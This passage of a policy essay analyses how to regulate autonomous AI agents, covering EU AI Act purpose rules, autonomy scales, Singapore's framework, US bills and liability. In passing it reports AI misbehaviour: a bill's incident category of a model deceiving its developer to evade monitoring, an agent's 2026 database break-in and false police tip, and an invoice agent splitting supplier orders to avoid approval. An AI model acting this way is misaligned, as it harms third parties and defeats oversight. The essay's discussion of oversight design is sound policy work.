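A provider might also divide a system into harmless parts. The European Commission would assess these "split architectures" as a whole, and it applies the same principle to agents that work through linked actions. A regulator who followed this approach could find that a combination of services has a purpose that no single service has, much as agency can belong to a whole system. But the principle applies only if the parts together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, so it would not cover a combination that nobody intended.

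### Customers who change the purpose

Customers can also decide what a system is for. Under Article 25, a customer who changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must normally help the new provider by sharing technical documents and known failure modes and by giving access for tests.

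In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to screen job applications, but an employee of one customer does so anyway. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system and face fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its managers might find out only when a rejected applicant asks how the company made the decision. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could take on a provider's duties without realising it.

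So a law about purpose can apply to a change that a company's management never decided on, though the result may be unfair. Article 25 excuses the original provider from helping if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in this example would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to carry them out. The exception gives sellers another reason to add such terms to their licences.

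Still, the trigger is a change of purpose, and a service can become more autonomous without one. The bicycle firm's invoice service paid bills both before and after the four changes. Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the firm would take on no new duties under Article 25, however independent the service became. If the firm had used the original service to rank job applicants, the duties could have applied at once, even if a manager had read every ranking.

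A law aimed at agents could use a different list of purposes that includes "acts without approval". It would still not cover the bicycle firm, because none of the four people had that purpose and no instructions or advertisements described the finished system. The timing of the AI Act's assessment adds to the problem. A provider must assess the intended use before it puts a system on the market, which in the bicycle firm's case was months before the service became an agent.

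*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose and risk class of agentic systems can be harder to identify, and that a system may move into a stricter class when somebody puts it to a new use. It advises operators to anticipate which modifications will bring new duties. That is sensible for a firm that knows it is modifying a system, but a clerk who adds an instruction to an invoice program probably doesn't think of that as a modification.

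Lawmakers could extend the rule to cover what a provider should foresee, as well as what it intends. The Commission's treatment of general-purpose products already goes some way in this direction. Under this standard, a seller could be responsible if its own memory, schedule and payment settings predictably combine into a system that acts without approval. The rule would cover agents the seller foresaw but didn't want, and some it failed to foresee, but not a connection that the customer's IT department wrote without telling the seller.

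### Global coordination

A rule against building agents works only where somebody enforces it. According to *Comments on CAIS*, Drexler thought that AI services would make it much easier to prevent the development of unbounded agents, by improving coordination and surveillance, if the political will existed. Ngo expected that people would eventually be able to build unified agents with unbounded goals, and that these would overtake systems of services by improving themselves more efficiently. He thought it unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people from building them, because coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it. He was less confident in the broader argument that includes this point than in his other objections.

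Drexler's side can partly answer this objection by pointing to recent products. Several of the largest steps towards autonomy in 2026, such as Anthropic's change of default and OpenAI's launch of Dots, were public decisions by companies that a regulator could easily identify. A government could require evidence or permission before such a change without supervising individual users. This requirement would also affect people who drift into using agents, because a default applies to everyone who never opens the settings.

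Rules that forbid building agents can reach foreign companies without a world treaty. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so an American or Chinese company has to follow European rules for the products it sells there.

But Ngo was worried about unbounded agents, and someone could build one without ever launching a product. A laboratory can run an agent internally, and a programmer can release one as a weekend project, as Steinberger did with OpenClaw. A company that sells nothing in Europe can also ignore European law.

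How much these gaps matter depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 200 groups around the world could build a dangerous agent, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. Without a rule, the expected number of dangerous agents is 10. A rule that completely stops 95% of the groups leaves ten of them free, and the expected number falls to 0.5. If each agent does a limited amount of damage, the rule prevents 95% of it. If a single agent is enough for a catastrophe, what matters is the chance that at least one group builds one:

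1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Without the rule, that chance would be almost 100%, so the rule would still be well worth having. But a 40% chance of catastrophe is far too high for a society to rely on the rule alone.

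## Rules based on measured autonomy

If agents can arise without anyone deciding to build one, a regulator can base rules on what a system does rather than what its builder intended. Speed limits work this way, since they apply whether or not a driver meant to speed. A similar rule for AI would cover the bicycle firm's invoice service, even though none of the four people who changed it wanted an agent. But autonomy is harder to measure than speed, because researchers have proposed several measures that can give different results for the same system.

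### What the user still does

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For AI agents it uses five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The levels depend on the user's role:

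| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

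Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Even a very capable agent is at a low autonomy level if it has to consult the user before each action. This is close to Drexler's view, but Feng and colleagues' proposal for using the levels would also apply to agents that nobody planned. An independent body would test an agent and issue an *autonomy certificate*, which states the highest level at which the agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. The connection to the bank could therefore have invalidated the invoice service's certificate, whatever the head of IT intended.

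Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. Testers first give the agent a set of tasks to do without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with a person who can only approve or refuse, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

This procedure doesn't distinguish between agents that fail without help because their developers made them wait for approval and agents that fail because they aren't very good. An invoice program that paid the wrong suppliers every night would be rated as having low autonomy, even if nobody at the firm was watching it.

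A single level may also be too simple to describe a whole system. The invoice service waits for the clerk before it pays a large bill, which is level 4, but pays small bills by itself, which is close to level 5. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a subagent that consulted its orchestrator at every step would count as closely supervised even with no person involved. A law based on these levels would have to count only people as users.

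A rule based on autonomy levels would also have to specify which scheme of levels it uses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an overview of such schemes, includes one based on the agent's role instead of the user's. At level 2 of that scheme, the AI is a "consultant" that acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent is in charge of the work.

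### Code, tests and records

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) assesses agents by reading the code around the model, which is cheaper and safer than running them. It scores ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, on the actions each could take, the environment it ran in, how its agents interacted, how involved people were, and how well people could see what it was doing. Part of the scoring consists of looking up a setting, such as the one in AutoGen that makes an agent ask for human input after every step, only at the end, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight got the highest score for actions because they could run any code.

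Three researchers scored the applications, and they measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often the raters agreed and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The overall score was 0.64, which is fairly good. The score for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that are hard to assess from the code. Such low agreement would be a serious problem for a regulator, because what a system can do is one of the first things they need to know.

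Code also doesn't fully show how people are involved. One agent in an application may talk to a person while several others work without human input, and an inspector who checks only whether a person is "in the loop" would find that one is. At the bicycle firm, an inspector who read the original program would have found a clerk approving every payment, because the waiver, the connections and the schedule all came later.

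Capability tests measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model fails half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Anthropic cites an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models can do longer tasks. Such estimates help regulators decide which models to watch, but they would not have changed during the invoice example. The firm used the same model throughout, and a person could deal with each invoice in a few minutes.

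Records of actual use come closer to what a rule on measured autonomy needs. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million actions from its programming interface for autonomy and risk, each on a ten-point scale. Routine checks that a computer system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. A rule based on autonomy alone could therefore cover the routine checks but not the riskier retrieval of medical records.

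These records have gaps too. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, can't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and relies on Claude's judgement. Claude found some human involvement in 73% of the actions, but manual checks showed that it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Nobody can collect these records until people start using a system.

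### Why capability and use diverge

The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the time of Anthropic's study, far less than METR's five hours. Anthropic points out that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is how long a task would take a person, and a model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. But Anthropic also took the steady growth in turn length as a sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

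Such a gap has ordinary causes. At work, unlike in a test, the model stops to ask questions, people interrupt it to make corrections, and a mistake may reach a customer. Users also need time to trust a system, and trust comes more easily when they can check the results. A programmer can run code to see if it works, but checking a legal opinion may take as much expertise as writing one. Anthropic therefore thinks trust may develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

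With an overhang, autonomy can rise quickly without a better model, because a company only has to change a setting. Anthropic did this in August when it made auto mode the default. A regulator who watched only for new models would have missed the change.

People can also give an AI agent goals that its model cannot reach, as they did with Auto-GPT in 2023. This did little harm while the program was searching the web, but with access to a bank account, it could have lost money because its model was weak. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not cover such a program.

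### Scoring the invoice service

A regulator could combine several measures in one score. The scale below is an untested illustration. A system gets 0 to 3 points on each of four questions, for a maximum of 12.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a person approve? | Every action | Each batch | Some actions | Few or none |
| Can the firm reverse the hardest action to undo? | Yes, by deleting a draft | Yes, with some work | Only with an outsider's help | No |
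| What can the system reach? | Files that people give it | The firm's own systems | One outside system | Several outside systems |
| How long does it run unattended? | One batch | A day | A week | Indefinitely |

The bicycle firm's service starts at zero and rises as follows:

| Stage | Approval | Reversibility | Reach | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
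| Approval waived below 500 euros | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Connected to email and the bank | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Runs every night | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Memory and the clerk's instruction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The waiver adds only one point because the clerk still uploads the payment file each Friday. The connections add seven because the service can now send emails, which nobody can take back, and small payments can leave the account without anyone seeing them.

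Suppose a firm whose system scores six or more has to name one person to list all the system's settings and decide whether the combination is acceptable. This rule would take effect when the head of IT connected the accounts. To work out the score, the head of IT would have to find out which payments a person checks, and would then learn about the waiver. A threshold of nine would take effect one step later, when the accountant set up the nightly runs.

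Connecting the outside accounts would still have crossed the lower threshold if the firm had made its changes in a different order. The other three changes total four points, and the accounts always add at least six.

The clerk's instruction was the most far-reaching of the changes, but it adds nothing to the score. None of the four questions is about goals, so a service that pays bills gets the same score as one that also tries to prevent disputes. A score based on the settings would stay at 11 even after the service began asking suppliers to split their orders, because the settings would not have changed. Someone scoring the service from its payment records would see that the clerk now approves almost nothing, and would raise the score to 12. A regulator would therefore need both the settings and the records.

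### Singapore's framework

Singapore has written the most detailed guidance of this kind. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, presented it in Davos in January 2026, according to the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

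The current version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reflects comments from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its *action-space*, the range of things it can do. An agent that can only read a database can't damage it, however independently it works. Under the framework, organisations should consider how bad a mistake would be, whether they could reverse it, which outside systems the agent can reach and how freely it chooses its steps. The framework sets no numerical threshold, and its risk factors don't include whether anyone meant to build an agent.

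One of its case studies comes from Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. Dayos scored each kind of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the solution. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

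Dayos reports that the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. Parts of its classification are also debatable. An ordinary mistake in a password reset is easy to reverse, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may copy the account's files before the next audit.

IMDA also recommends procedures for managing changes, because small changes can have a large effect in a complex system. The bicycle firm needed this advice but didn't know it had an agent, and a voluntary framework will mostly reach firms that already know they have one.

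### American standards and bills

In February, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the aim as agents that people adopt with confidence, that work securely for their users and that can operate together. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work, none of which is limiting autonomy: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

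The work on identity could still help with measurement. If every action had a reliable label showing which agent took it and for whom, investigators could connect actions that now look unrelated. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the standards to influence what governments buy and how supervisors act, so they may matter even if they stay voluntary.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, defined some serious incidents by the model's behaviour. These included loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade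 monitoring in a way that adds to catastrophic risk. Both counted even if the developer never intended them.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, adds that the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and let the government stop a model in an emergency. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so the details may change.

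### Liability without proof of intent

A prohibition applies before anyone has suffered harm, so lawmakers have to define the forbidden system in advance. Under liability rules, companies may build any system they like but have to pay for the damage it causes, and a court need not decide whether the system was an agent.

Proposals differ in how much the developer's state of mind matters. An Illinois bill would limit lawsuits over very large harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a federal bill from Trahan that would instead make it easier for third parties to sue.

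A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose *strict liability* for catastrophic harm, which means the developer pays whether or not it was at fault. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, and a developer could not escape a claim just by showing that a customer had clicked "allow".

The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability gives developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected $4 million of damage (4% of $100 million). Under strict liability, the developer always pays for its accidents, so it saves money by taking the precaution. If victims have to prove recklessness and succeed only one time in ten, the precaution reduces the developer's expected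 payments by only $400,000, so the developer has a financial reason to skip it.

This incentive weakens when the damage is greater than the company can pay. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so if its model does $1 trillion of damage, it bears only a twentieth of the cost. Liability therefore works best for harms of limited size. A government worried about a catastrophe also needs the power to stop a model beforehand, which the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose as well.

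Liability for unintended actions would cover cases like the break-ins of 2026. The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered was a third party, and it could have claimed for any losses without showing that Anthropic wanted or expected the attack. But this liability depends on incident reports, because victims can sue only if they know what happened and whose model did it. The Philadelphia police didn't learn where the false tip had come from until Anthropic told them.

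It would help the bicycle firm less, because the main harm from split invoices is that the firm loses control of its own payments, and the firm is a customer rather than a third party.

### Changes after release

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product liability, treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters it substantially and in a way the developer couldn't have foreseen. Developers can object that they shouldn't be responsible for settings that customers change, but a developer can foresee that customers will switch off approvals if the product has a button for it. The bank connection that the head of IT wrote is a harder case. Under the bill, victims could claim from developers, distributors and the firms that use the system, and each would pay according to how much it contributed to the harm.

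The same objection applies to autonomy certificates. Feng and colleagues expect the developer to renew a certificate after a change, but the developer of the invoice service may never hear about the bank connection. A regulator could instead require whoever makes the change to renew the certificate, and require the seller's software to help. The software already records its own approval rules and schedule, so it could show an updated score before the customer confirms a new setting. It would still miss connections the customer had built separately.

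Regulators could also set rules for defaults. Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications they examined kept AutoGen's defaults, though one regularly ran code outside the framework's protected area. A rule about defaults would reach many customers who never think about autonomy.

### Scores that depend on a click

Firms would have an incentive to stay just below any threshold. Suppose the invoice service had access to the bank but not to email, and sent small payments every night without approval. It would score 2 for approval, 2 for reversibility, 2 for reach and 3 for unattended time, a total of 9. The firm could then require a clerk to press a button each morning to release the whole batch. Approval would drop to 1 and unattended time to 0, bringing the total to 5, which is below the threshold. Nothing else would change if the clerk pressed the button without reading the list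 of payments.

Feng and colleagues notice a similar problem in companies' safety policies. An agent that can earn money by itself may look more dangerous than one that needs permission, but if a user can give that permission with one click, the risks are similar. An approval step should therefore lower a system's score only if it works. The firm could test the step by planting a few false payments, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. If the step let most of them through, it would not lower the score.

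As an easier check, IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A low refusal rate proves little, as with Claude Code, but response times are more informative because someone who approves 60 payments in four seconds can't have checked them all.

A firm could also divide a system into parts that each score below the threshold. This is awkward for regulators because dividing systems can be good practice. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends several narrow agents instead of one with unrestricted access. A regulator would have to score the parts together whenever one can pass information or instructions to another, much as the European Commission proposes to assess divided systems as a whole.

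### The burden on harmless automation

A standing order for the rent would score 10 points on the illustrative scale because it pays without approval, the tenant needs the landlord's help to get the money back, it uses an outside system and it runs indefinitely. That is more than the invoice service scored when it first got access to the bank, even though a standing order only ever pays the same amount to the same landlord.

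Lawmakers could solve this by covering only systems in which a model chooses what to do, which would exclude standing orders, payroll programs and thermostats. The rule would still cover an agent that sends meeting reminders, which also scores 10 if it emails colleagues every day without approval. The four questions leave out how bad a mistake would be, which a usable scale would have to include, as IMDA and Dayos do. But severity is harder to judge than whether an approval step exists, and a firm filling in its own form has a reason to rate severity low.

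The duties can also be light. If crossing a threshold only requires somebody to write down the settings and sign the list, a mistaken score wastes a few hours of work. Requiring an outside audit may lead small firms to give up useful automation or stop reporting it.

### Anthropic's case against mandatory approval

Anthropic argued in February that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argued that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, and should leave the form of supervision open while the methods of measurement are still developing.

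The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion and in removing approval steps from its own products. Its lobbying has drawn similar suspicion. In October, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft law that the company had circulated in Congress, writing that its business interests seemed to have outweighed its safety concerns (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

This is still a good argument against requiring approval for *every* action. Anthropic's later experiment supports it, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands, although the company ran that experiment too. IMDA recommends requiring approval for a few important actions, such as large payments or deleting a database. The argument is much weaker against that rule, because people who see five requests a week can read them.

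Anthropic's alternative is also harder to enforce. An inspector can see whether an approval step exists, but "in a position to intervene" could describe an engineer who watches a screen all day or a manager who receives a log every month. To turn that phrase into a rule, a regulator would have to say how quickly a person must be able to stop the system and how many planted errors that person must catch.
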